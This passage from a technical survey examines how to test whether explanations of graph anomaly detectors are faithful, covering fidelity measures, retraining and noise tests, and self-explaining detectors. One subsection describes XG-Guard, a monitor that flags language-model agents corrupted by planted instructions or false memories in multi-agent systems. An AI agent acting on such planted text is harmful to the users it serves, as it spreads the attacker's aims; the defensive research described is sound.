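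| B, C and D | 4 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Average over single neighbours | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 of 3 |

Removing B lowers the score from 4 to 1, which is a good result. Keeping only B raises it to 10, so the signed gap is 4 − 10 = −6. If a lower gap is better, B looks far more sufficient than an explanation that reproduces the score exactly. The absolute gap of 6 correctly shows that B alone reproduces the score worse than a neighbour picked at random.

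The signed form is less of a problem when the output is a probability close to 1, because the output has little room to rise. But gaps of 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, so Amara and colleagues take the absolute value of each gap before averaging.

The harmonic mean of the two measures, often called the characterisation score, is

$$\text{Char} = \frac{2\,\text{Fidelity}^+\,(1-\text{Fidelity}^-)}{\text{Fidelity}^+ + (1-\text{Fidelity}^-)}$$

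In their X-StrGNN paper, Nekka and colleagues divide both measures by the largest drop the detector can show, which they find by masking all the evidence. This makes detectors with different levels of confidence easier to compare, but a graph with all its evidence masked is about as far from the training data as a test input can be.

If a node with no neighbours scores 0, the largest drop for A is 4. The pair B and D then has a Fidelity+ of 1 and an absolute gap of 0.5, which gives a characterisation score of 0.67. B alone gets 1.15 with the signed gap, which is above the intended maximum of 1, and −3 with the absolute gap. The formula makes sense only when both measures lie between 0 and 1.

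Faithfulness scores also depend on which label is used. Amara and colleagues use the probability of the true label. For a false alarm, the true label is "normal", and removing the edges that caused the alarm makes that label more probable, so a correct explanation would have a negative necessity score. Tests of explanations for alerts should use the detector's own score or prediction.

All these measures examine a single input, so an explanation can pass by coincidence. If D's feature were 5 instead of 2, A would score 5, and keeping only D would also give 5. D would have a sufficiency gap of 0 while supplying a third of the sum. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, use a more general measure of unfaithfulness that would expose this:

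$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \left\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \right\rVert_2$$

The set $K$ contains the node $u$ and copies of it with small changes to its features or a few rewired edges. The function $t$ applies the same explanation $E_u$ to every copy, and the formula averages the differences in output. In the example, raising B's feature by 0.3 raises A's score to 5.1, while keeping only D still gives 5, so the outputs differ by 0.1.

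Agarwal and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this measure. The limit grows with the size of the network's weights, so the same kind of explanation may look less faithful on a more sensitive detector. It is therefore safest to compare explainers on the same detector.

### Two names with two meanings

Papers use the name Fidelity+ for different measures. Nekka and colleagues use it for removing the explanation in the X-StrGNN paper, but for keeping only the explanation in the X-AddGraph paper from the same month. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a third procedure, which starts from an empty input and adds features in order of importance. The faster the prediction rises, the higher the fidelity.

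X-AddGraph's test never removed the explanation, so its Fidelity+ of 1.00 does not mean, as it usually would, that removing the explanation eliminated the score. The term "sufficiency" can also mislead. *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explainers (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), defines it as the drop in output when only the explanation remains, so a low value means the explanation is sufficient.

### Saturation and the size of an explanation

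An explanation that contains all of A's neighbours scores perfectly on every measure in the table above but gives the analyst no useful information. Reports therefore usually include sparsity, the share of the input that an explanation leaves out.

X-AddGraph's explanations of the most confident alerts covered the whole neighbourhood (a sparsity of 0.000) and had an average fidelity of 1.00. For a random sample of edges, the explanations left out 75% of the neighbourhood, and fidelity averaged 1.092 with a standard deviation of 0.280. The random sample was the only group in which the test had much chance of revealing a fault, and fidelity there did deviate from 1. Values above 1 mean that the omitted edges had lowered the score.

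*FlowX* recommends comparing explainers only at similar sparsity, because smaller explanations tend to do worse on both fidelity measures. A shared size budget can still be unfair to an explainer that gives weight to very few edges. If its mask covers 5% of the graph and the budget is 20%, arbitrary edges fill the remaining 15%. Amara and colleagues therefore set the budget below the size of the smallest mask in the comparison. Rathee and colleagues average over five budgets, from the top 1% of the mask to the top 50%.

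Explainers are also harder to tell apart at large budgets. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared explainers at budgets that kept between 10% and 90% of the edges. Its own method was clearly ahead at small budgets, but the gap narrowed as the budget grew, because the ranking of edges matters less when most of them are kept.

### Random floors and stability

A fidelity value means little unless it is compared with the scores of random explanations of the same size. In the four-node graph, the random baseline for a single neighbour is a necessity score of 0 and an absolute gap of 4. B's necessity score of 3 is well above the baseline, but its gap of 6 is worse than the baseline.

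In real tests, the floor set by removing random edges can be high. On the detector StrGNN, removing random edges produced 0.228 of the largest possible drop, compared with 0.317 for removing the edges that X-StrGNN chose.

Agarwal and colleagues compared explainers with random baselines on nine real datasets. The baselines, especially the one that picked random edges, scored about as well as published explainers on faithfulness, and sometimes better. Without the baselines, readers could have taken the same scores as evidence that the explainers worked.

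A low result in a stability check, like the one in the X-StrGNN study, does not always mean that the explanations are unfaithful. Suppose a detector scores each node by the largest error among its edges, and a node has edges with errors of 6 and 5.9. If the second error rises to 6.1, the score comes from the second edge instead, and a faithful explanation has to change too. In a related result, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the instability of gradient explanations has an upper limit that depends on the network's weights.

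One way to separate the two sources is to rerun the explainer on the same input with a different random seed. The detector has not changed, so any difference in the explanation must come from the explainer.

### Removing only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues reduce distribution shift by changing less of the graph. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that keeps each edge of a set with probability $\alpha$. Their robust fidelity measures are

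$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\right]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G) - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\right]$$

The first removes each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$. The second keeps the whole explanation and keeps each edge outside it with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ recovers the ordinary measures. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, with 50 random samples for each measurement.

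To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues damaged planted patterns that determine the labels by known amounts, removing some correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good necessity measure should fall steadily as the damage increases, giving a rank correlation of −1. Across four datasets and two kinds of network, the correlation for ordinary Fidelity+ ranged from −1.00 to +1.00 and was positive in four of the eight cases. For the robust version, it was −0.99 or −1.00 in seven of the eight.

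In the eighth it had +1.00, the exact reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network generalised poorly on the dataset. The network may also not have used the planted pattern, in which case a faithful measure should not have favoured that pattern.

Robust fidelity does not solve the saturation problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole graph still gets the best possible score.

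It also makes redundancy harder to detect. If the explanation for the earlier node with errors of 6, 6 and 1 is the two edges with error 6, removing both lowers the score by 5. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, both disappear in one sample in a hundred on average, so the expected drop is 0.05. There is about a 60% chance that none of fifty samples removes both edges. A low value could therefore mean that the detector ignored these edges or that either one was enough to keep the score high.

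### Retraining on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval instead gives the network a chance to get used to damaged graphs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect an explainer's explanations for every graph in the dataset.
2. Remove the top fraction $t$ of the explanatory edges from the training and test graphs.
3. Continue training the network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat for larger values of $t$.

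The score is $\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy}(t)$. If accuracy falls even after the extra training, the removed edges contained information the network could not get elsewhere.

Amara and colleagues tried this on artificial graphs with planted house or grid patterns. Without the extra training, accuracy fell even when they removed the irrelevant edges first. With the extra training, removing irrelevant edges did not lower accuracy, but removing the planted patterns lowered it sharply. At least part of the fall in the ordinary test therefore came from distribution shift.

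Removing edges at random took away more informative edges than removing those chosen by integrated gradients, PGExplainer and three other methods. But on all but one dataset, random removal also did about as much damage as removing the true explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest that losing a few edges is enough to spoil a pattern. GNNExplainer performed about as well as both random and true explanations, so its result does not show which it is closer to.

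How edges were removed also mattered a lot. Accuracy fell by tenths when Amara and colleagues deleted edges, but only by hundredths when they set the edges' weights to zero. They conclude that a network can still learn from edges that a mask has supposedly removed.

The main objection to GInX-Eval is that the retrained network is not the detector that raised the alert. If the original detector relied on one of two redundant clues, the retrained one can switch to the other, and the first will appear unimportant in the test. The score also measures an explainer's performance over a whole labelled dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a particular alert is faithful.

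Retraining can also leak information. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for ROAR, an older image-based method that removes the pixels an explainer chose and retrains on the resulting images. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class, so accuracy stays high even though the important pixels are gone. GInX-Eval could have the same weakness, because the graphs it retrains on also depend on the explainer's choices.

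F-Fidelity avoids the leak by training the network once on inputs with random parts missing and using that same network to test every explainer. During the test, it never removes a larger share of the input than was missing in training. The researchers checked the measure by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explainers, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures, while ordinary fidelity sometimes ranked random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. The experiments covered images, text and time series, but not graphs. F-Fidelity also tests a modified network instead of the original.

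### Replacing information instead of removing it

A test can also leave the network alone and put something realistic in place of the missing information. Rathee and colleagues use a measure called RDT-fidelity, which keeps the explanation's features, replaces all the others with values drawn at random from the dataset, and records how often the predicted label stays the same:

$$F(S) = \Pr_Z\left[\hat y\big(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M)\big) = \hat y(X)\right]$$

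Here $\hat y$ is the predicted label, $M$ marks the features in the explanation and $Z$ contains the random values.

In the four-node graph, we keep the features of A and the neighbour in the explanation, and replace the other neighbours' features with random draws from 0, 10, 0 and 2. If the explanation is B, the alert remains in every draw, so the fidelity is 1. If it is C or D, the alert remains only when at least one of the two random values is 10, which happens 44% of the time. The random floor is the average fidelity over the three neighbours, 0.63. An empty explanation would score 0.58.

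Each random value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be. For example, a browser process with the network traffic of a database server would be a strange input, even though each occurs in the data.

*NICE* (2026) applies a similar idea to messages. Luo and colleagues observe that a mask both removes the information in a message and makes the message smaller. If the kept edges account for 40% of the total squared length of a layer's messages and the mask sets the others to zero, the total falls to 40% of its original value. The next layer then receives smaller vectors, and the effect builds up with depth. Luo and colleagues call this scale drift and found it even when the mask kept exactly the right edges.

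They replace part of the message with noise of the same length:

$$\text{masking: } \rho\, m \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon, \quad \lVert\epsilon\rVert = \lVert m\rVert$$

The direction of $\epsilon$ is random. For a message of length 5 with $\rho = 0.25$, masking reduces the length to 1.25. The noise version has an expected squared length of 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 25 = 25, the same as the original message.

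Luo and colleagues compared the two operations on two tasks that involve rings in molecules. When they kept the true explanation and disturbed everything else, noise moved the network's internal vectors 70.9% less than masking did and weakened the prediction 78.8% less. The separate results for true and random explanations are less encouraging:

| Task | Edges kept | Prediction loss with masking | Prediction loss with noise |
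|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | True explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | True explanation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

With noise, keeping random edges preserved the prediction almost as well as keeping the explanation's edges. A faithfulness test has to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and on these figures noise does this no better than masking. The experiment does support the diagnosis of scale drift, in that a large part of the prediction loss under masking comes from the masking itself, whichever edges the explanation contains.

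### When explainers disagree

In *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues compared five explainers on two traffic datasets and noted that different methods may return different explanations for the same detector. Rathee and colleagues found something similar in a larger comparison of nine explainers on four kinds of network and six datasets, where no explainer was best on all their measures.

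Explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two methods may explain different quantities, or one may mask messages while the other deletes edges. Each may also have found a different sufficient set. A fair comparison uses the same explained quantity, type of removal and size budget for both methods. If the explanations still differ, removing both sets together can help show why. If removing either set alone leaves the score unchanged but removing both lowers it, the detector had redundant evidence and each explainer found part of it.

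Rathee and colleagues also describe a test of whether an explainer finds edges that were added to change a prediction. They connect misclassified nodes to training nodes that share their correct label, then retrain the network. If it now classifies a node correctly, the added edges, called decoys, probably caused the change. The test then measures what share of the decoys the explanation contains and what share of the explanation consists of decoys. Decoys give stronger evidence of what the network used than a pattern already in the data, but only for the retrained network and the nodes whose predicted label changed.

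In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) instead measure how much an explanation helps new networks generalize. They train the networks to focus on the nodes that an explainer marked as important, then test them on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without this guidance. The idea is that true causes, unlike accidental correlations, remain useful when the data change.

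The study covered 11,200 networks trained on two artificial and two molecular datasets, with explanations from eight explainers. With one type of network, guidance from the known correct explanations improved accuracy by up to 10.6% in the main results. With another type, it lowered accuracy on two of the four splits of one molecular dataset. On one artificial dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero because the procedure reduced their explanations to a generic three-node path. That path occurred almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the guidance had no effect. The published scores are also biased upward because each is the highest over several test sets.

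Even a reliable version of this score would not measure faithfulness to a detector. A network trained to focus on the edge counts that leaked into Velox would probably generalise badly, so an explanation that correctly identified the leak would get a low score.

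## Detectors that explain themselves, and false explanations that pass the tests

A self-explaining detector outputs an explanation as part of computing its score, whereas a post-hoc explainer infers how a finished detector used its input. *Towards Self-Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues for the self-explaining design because a post-hoc explainer is trained separately from the detector, which risks wrong or biased explanations. The self-explaining design also avoids running a second method for every alert.

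Many such models first select a small part of the graph and then compute their output from that part alone. This doesn't guarantee that the selected part is a faithful explanation, because the selection step takes the whole graph as input and its choice of nodes can carry information about everything it left out.

### SIGNET: scoring a graph by part of it

Liu and colleagues' detector, SIGNET, scores whole graphs, such as molecules, and trains only on normal ones. It compares each graph with its dual hypergraph, in which every edge becomes a node and every node becomes a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of nodes. The dual of the four-node graph has three nodes, A–B, A–C and A–D. The hyperedge for A contains all three, and those for B, C and D contain one each.

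The score takes five steps:

1. An extractor network gives each node $i$ a weight $p_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Each edge receives the product of its endpoints' weights, $p_i p_j$, which SIGNET then rescales.
3. SIGNET multiplies the features of nodes and edges by these weights.
4. One network turns the weighted graph into a vector $h$, and another turns the weighted hypergraph into a vector $h^*$.
5. SIGNET measures how well the two vectors match, relative to the other graphs in the same batch.

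For graph $i$, the score is

$$s_i = -\left[\ell(h_i, h_i^*) + \ell(h_i^*, h_i)\right], \qquad \ell(h_i, h_i^*) = \log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_i^*)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. Training makes the vectors match on normal graphs, and an anomalous graph should break the match. The nodes and edges with the highest weights serve as the explanation.

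The explanation is less complete than the design suggests. Step 3 scales down features but keeps every edge, so an unselected node's connections still affect both vectors. The weights are also fractional, so a node with a weight of 0.4 may be left off the displayed list even though the score still uses its features at 40% of their original values.

Another concern is that the training objective rewards the extractor for choosing whatever makes the two descriptions agree, since agreement lowers the anomaly score. On an anomalous graph, the extractor might therefore favour the parts that look normal, much as a mask fitted to an event's actual type does in KAIROS.

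Liu and colleagues tested the explanations on six datasets where the correct explanation is known. Three are artificial. In one, normal graphs contain a five-node house and anomalous graphs contain a five-node ring. Two others turn images of handwritten digits into graphs of image patches. One digit is the normal class, and the correct explanation is the set of patches that contain ink. The sixth is MUTAG, the dataset of molecules, in which mutagenic molecules are the anomalies and their nitro and amino groups are the correct explanation.

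The measure was AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen node from the correct answer has a higher weight than one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. SIGNET scored 68% to 78% for nodes and 73% to 83% for edges. GNNExplainer, applied to three other detectors, scored 39% to 53% for nodes. PGExplainer did better with some detectors, and it beat SIGNET on edges in one artificial dataset, 82.5% to 79.5%.

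SIGNET was also the best detector on 10 of 16 datasets. On MUTAG, its detection AUC was 87.7%, compared with 65.1% for the best alternative. But its explanation results measure plausibility, since they involve no removal test.

### GRAM: dividing a graph's score among its nodes

Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, avoid an extractor altogether. They train a network on normal graphs to compress each graph into a vector $z$ and rebuild the graph from it. If $h_n$ is the vector of node $n$ after message passing, the scores are

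$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_n}, \qquad s_n = \sum_i \phi(\alpha_i^{\top} h_n), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\phi$ is the network's activation function. This is close to gradient times input, applied to the nodes' internal vectors and using one average gradient for all of them. The node scores add up exactly to the graph's score. But each $h_n$ already contains messages from up to four steps away, so a node's share may come mostly from its neighbours' features.

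Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with two seven-node graphs, a binary tree and a pair of rings that share one node. The shared node has an average score of 2.91, while the other ring nodes have 2.23 or 2.24. The double ring scores 16.32 in total and the tree 12.65. However, they set all the network's weights by hand, so the double ring would score higher even if rings were normal and trees anomalous. The example shows that the score responds to how well connected a node is, but not that GRAM learned what is normal.

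GRAM had the highest detection AUC on six of nine real and artificial datasets and the second highest on the other three. Its node explanations scored 84% to 86% on MUTAG and both digit datasets. When Yang and colleagues reran SIGNET on MUTAG, it scored 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points, below its published 75.6%. GCNAE, an ordinary reconstruction-based detector, scored 82.5% on the same molecules without any explainer, while GRAM scored 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. A detector's plain node scores can match the expected pattern about as well as a method built for explanation.

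A second experiment tested whether GRAM could find a faulty device. Each graph was a wireless network with a source, a target and four relays. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on 160,000 normal examples to predict the maximum throughput. They then halved one relay's communication rate in each of 1,000 new examples. GRAM gave the faulty relay the highest score in 61.6% of cases, compared with 42.9% for the next best method and about 25% for guessing.

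This is good evidence about what actually went wrong, because the experimenters caused the fault themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what drove an alert. GRAM takes the gradient of the predicted throughput without comparing the prediction with the actual throughput, which is the problem Idé and Abe identified for detectors that predict a number. GRAM also has to be trained on many separate graphs, so it does not suit a single large social network.

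### XG-Guard: tracing suspicion to words

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies graph anomaly detection to groups of language-model agents that solve tasks together. Each agent is a node, and an edge means that one agent passes its output to another. An attacker who corrupts one agent, for example with planted instructions or false memories, can mislead the others through that agent's output.

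Their detector, XG-Guard, computes one vector for an agent's whole response and one for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Message passing adds information from neighbouring agents. The average over all agents represents the theme of the conversation, and an agent is suspicious if its vectors lie far from that theme. After standardising the response-level score $\hat s^{\,r}$ and the token-level score $\hat s^{\,t}$, XG-Guard combines them:

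$$s = \hat s^{\,r} + c\,\hat s^{\,t}, \qquad c = \text{Cov}(\hat s^{\,r}, \hat s^{\,t})$$

A token contributes $c$ times its distance from the theme. Suppose an agent has a response-level score of 1 and a token-level score of 2. With $c = 0.5$ the total is 2, half of it from the tokens, but with $c = -0.5$ the total is 0, and the most unusual tokens reduce the score the most. The value of $c$ depends on all the agents, so the same word can raise suspicion in one conversation and lower it in another.

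These contributions explain only the second term. The response-level score has no breakdown by word. Each token's vector also includes the vector of the whole response and information from other agents, so its contribution does not come from that token alone.

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on six combinations of task and attack in each of four communication layouts. Its AUC ranged from 87.1% to 99.6% and was higher than that of every other unsupervised method in all 24 settings. In one setting, with memory attacks on agents arranged in a star, the share of agents giving malicious or wrong answers after three rounds fell from 26% to 0.67%. Token scores can make detection worse if they are combined poorly. For tool attacks in a tree layout, AUC was 99.6% with the full method and 90.7% without tokens, but 48.3% with a simple average of the two scores.

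The evidence for the explanations consists of case studies. XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "find the personal details", but sometimes punctuation marks too. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which can store the meaning of nearby words in the vector for a comma. Highlighting a comma could therefore be faithful to the calculation without giving an analyst any useful information.

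### Comparison with random explanations

An early test cast doubt on self-explaining models in general. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of four models with random subgraphs of the same size, on two datasets of molecules and two of artificial graphs. The three measures were Fidelity+, Fidelity− and the change in label probabilities when only the explanation remains.

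They set aside two cases in which a model classified too poorly to judge. In the remaining results, random subgraphs did at least as well as the explanations in 15 of 42 comparisons. One model classified every graph in an artificial dataset correctly, but removing its explanations changed only 1% of the outcomes, while removing random subgraphs changed 50%. The same model's explanations did well on a dataset of molecules, where keeping only the explanation changed 7% of outcomes and keeping only a random subgraph changed 20%.

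Some of these models classify a graph by comparing it with learned prototypes. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that their explanations may be faithful when stated in terms of the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when the model translates them into nodes and edges.

### An explanation that only encodes the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, identify a more serious failure. They study models with two parts, an extractor $e$ that selects a subgraph $R$ and a classifier $g$ that receives only $R$:

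$$f(G) = g(e(G)), \qquad R = e(G)$$

Their main example uses graphs of red and blue nodes. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no bearing on the label. A model can nevertheless work as follows:

1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the violet node if blue is in the majority, and the green node otherwise.
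3. The classifier answers 1 if it receives the violet node, 0 if it receives the green one and 0.5 if it receives neither.

The model always predicts the correct label, but its explanation is always a node unrelated to that label. The extractor works out the label itself and uses the green and violet nodes to encode it. A second model could swap the two colours and be just as accurate, so the violet node would "explain" opposite labels in the two models.

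Standard tests can miss this. Take a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, for which the model answers 0 and gives the green node as its explanation:

| Test | What remains | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | Green | 0 | Passes as sufficient |
| Remove the explanation | 3 red, 2 blue, violet | 0.5 | Passes as necessary |
| Remove edges outside the explanation | All the nodes | 0 | Passes as sufficient |
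| Remove two red nodes | 1 red, 2 blue, green, violet | 1 | Fails |

The explanation passes the first test because a graph with no red or blue nodes is a tie, which counts as 0. It passes the second because the classifier needs the green node, though only as a signal. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity measures are unsuitable for finding this kind of failure.

Training can favour such a code. Models of this type usually pay a penalty for large explanations. In SMGNN, one of the designs in the study, the loss for an extractor that gives every node a weight of 0 or 1 reduces to

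$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{|R|}{|V|}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss and $|V|$ is the number of nodes. The graph above has seven nodes. An honest explanation that lists all five red and blue nodes costs $5\lambda/7$, while the green node alone costs $\lambda/7$. No explanation with at least one node can cost less.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reach the lowest possible expected loss, including the penalty, under four conditions:

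1. The graph fully determines its label.
2. Every graph contains the same set of "anchor" nodes, with a different one available for each label.
3. The extractor marks each node as either relevant or irrelevant, with nothing in between, and marks at least one as relevant.
4. The model uses the training loss of GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin or SMGNN, five published designs.

The theorem establishes that such a solution exists. It does not imply that training will find it.

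A second theorem relaxes the condition on anchor nodes. The code can consist of small patterns instead of single nodes, and no pattern has to appear in every graph, as long as each graph contains at least one of the patterns reserved for its label. If these patterns are no larger than the true explanation, a model that uses them has an expected loss no higher than that of a model that gives the true explanation.

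### How often the tests reject false explanations

To measure how well faithfulness tests catch this failure, Azzolin and colleagues needed explanations they knew were false, so they produced models that pointed to irrelevant nodes, using three designs and four datasets. The explanations consisted of green or violet nodes in the colour task, background patches in digit images, hydrogen or carbon atoms in MUTAG, and a comma or full stop in short texts classified by sentiment.

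Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with ordinary training, and it sometimes rose. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92%.

A test rejects an explanation as insufficient if any of up to 50 permitted changes outside it alters the prediction. It rejects an explanation as unnecessary if any permitted change to the explanation leaves the prediction the same. The table gives the percentage of false explanations rejected, as a range over the three designs:

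| Measure | Colours | Digits | MUTAG | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Fidelity− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapping the rest of the graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Disturbing the node weights | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

On MUTAG, at least 95% of the false explanations passed Fidelity+. On the colours and texts, where the label depends on the nodes, nearly all of them passed Robust Fidelity−, which removes only edges.

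The last row is the measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two outputs. EST keeps the explanation and looks for the combination of other nodes and edges that changes the output most. The whole model, including the extractor, runs again on each reduced graph $G'$, so the test can reveal information that the extractor used but left out of the explanation. If EST could try every $G'$, an explanation would pass only if it preserved the prediction no matter what was added back, as the prime implicants described earlier do.

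There are far too many reduced graphs to try them all, so EST draws them at random, keeping each node outside the explanation with probability one half and then doing the same for the remaining edges. This is the main reason it rejects only about half of the false explanations on the colour task. Suppose a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the model follows the rule above exactly. Each draw has about a 2.8% chance of removing the blue majority, so 50 draws have a 76% chance of exposing the code. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, the chance is about 0.2% in 50 draws and only 4% in 1,000.

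The experiments fit this account. For one design on the colour task, raising the number of draws to as many as 1,000 increased EST's rejection rate from about 50% to about 65%. The texts probably have a similar problem, because a sentence can keep its tone after losing half its words.

A test that rejected every explanation would also do well in the table above, so Azzolin and colleagues also checked explanations that contained all the relevant information, on the colours and digits. EST wrongly rejected 1% to 7% of these. The test that swaps the rest of the graph wrongly rejected 35% to 93%, so its 99% on the digits is weaker evidence that it can tell false explanations from good ones. They did not run this check on MUTAG, where some of EST's rejections could come from the distribution shift that random removal causes. They accept the risk of false rejections because they consider wrongly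 rejecting a good explanation less harmful than trusting a false one.

Like the earlier measures of sufficiency, EST cannot detect an explanation padded with irrelevant nodes.

False explanations can also be plausible, showing what a person would expect while omitting a feature on which the model relies heavily. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues added coloured patches to the digit images, with a different colour for each digit, and produced models whose explanations showed only the digit. The models' accuracy was close to 100%, but it fell below 4% when the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits.

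### False explanations without manipulation

The same failure can arise without anyone planting it. Azzolin and colleagues trained models normally, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. On the digits, SMGNN classified 86.8% of images correctly while highlighting background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4%. On the texts, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations because GSAT returned the entire text each time.

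On the colour task, one GSAT model usually gave a single blue node as its explanation when blue was in the majority, and a single red node otherwise. Fidelity− rejected 0.9% of these explanations, while EST rejected 58.7%. The colours are relevant, but a single node doesn't show that the model had to count all the red and blue nodes. This resembles the hindsight bias that Schlichtkrull and colleagues found in GNNExplainer.

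### Which conditions carry over to anomaly detectors

These experiments all classify whole graphs, and none uses an anomaly detector, so applying the results to anomaly detection requires inference. Azzolin and colleagues do say their findings extend to classifying nodes. A model could label each node by whether it has more red or blue neighbours, and still encode the answer in green and violet nodes.

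The condition on anchor nodes is easy to meet in system logs. On a given machine, the same service manager, logging process and task scheduler are likely to appear in nearly every provenance graph. A supervised detector with an extractor could learn to select the logging process for attacks and the scheduler for benign activity. An analyst would then see the logging process in the explanation of every alert, and might waste time investigating it. If the detector scores single nodes, the anchors would have to lie within each node's receptive field, which is most likely for processes with many connections.

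The condition on labels is less certain to hold, because a log may not record enough to determine whether an attack took place. The theorem's perfect accuracy would then be impossible, but an extractor could still encode its best guess.

Detectors trained only on benign activity have no labels to encode, and the theorem does not cover them. SIGNET could have a related weakness because the same weights multiply both descriptions of the graph. Its extractor could in principle add a matching signal to both and raise their agreement regardless of the graph's content. GRAM and XG-Guard have no extractor, so they cannot encode information in the choice of a subgraph.

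EST would work on an anomaly detector if $d$ measured the change in the anomaly score, although distribution shift might make it reject good explanations more often there. A warning sign that is easier to check would be a common system process that keeps appearing in the explanations of unrelated alerts.

### Inconsistent and fragile explanations

Many self-explaining models are also inconsistent. If a model is given the part of the graph it selected as its explanation, it may select something different. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to message passing. The model scores each edge using the vectors of its endpoints, which depend on their neighbours. Fading some edges changes those vectors and therefore the scores of the remaining edges. In the four-node graph, for example, dropping A–C would change any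 edge score that uses the mean of A's neighbours.

Most of the changes affect edges that do not matter for the label. Tai and colleagues propose that a model learns a fixed signal for some edges, which marks them as important or unimportant wherever they appear, while the scores of other edges depend on their surroundings. To test this, they measured how closely the change in an edge's score followed the changes in neighbouring edges.

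The scores of important edges stayed largely stable when the penalty on explanation size was weak, but depended increasingly on the surrounding edges as the penalty grew. At the strongest setting, they followed their neighbours more closely than the scores of unimportant edges did, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. Forcing a model to give very short explanations can therefore worsen both its explanations and its predictions.

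Tai and colleagues use the inconsistency to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\left(0,\ \left(1 - \eta\,\left|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\right|\right) m^{(1)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up with 0.45, while one that goes from 0.7 to 0.65 keeps 0.665 and moves ahead of it. Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several designs and datasets for about 4% to 6% more computation.

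An explanation can be consistent without being faithful. In the colour task, the explanation for a graph with a red majority is the green node. Running the model on that node alone returns the same node, so this false explanation is perfectly consistent.

Small changes to the graph can also alter an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues cite work in which deliberate changes to the input drastically altered explanations but not the prediction, and they construct a case in which this happens to a false explanation. Their model encodes one of its labels in either of two irrelevant patterns, a star or a triangle, and selects whichever is smaller. Adding one edge between two tips of the star creates a triangle, so the explanation switches to the triangle while the label stays the same.

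A stability test would expose this model but not the one in the colour task, because that model's explanation changes only when the majority changes, and the correct label changes with it.

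## Whether matching a known attack shows that an explanation is right

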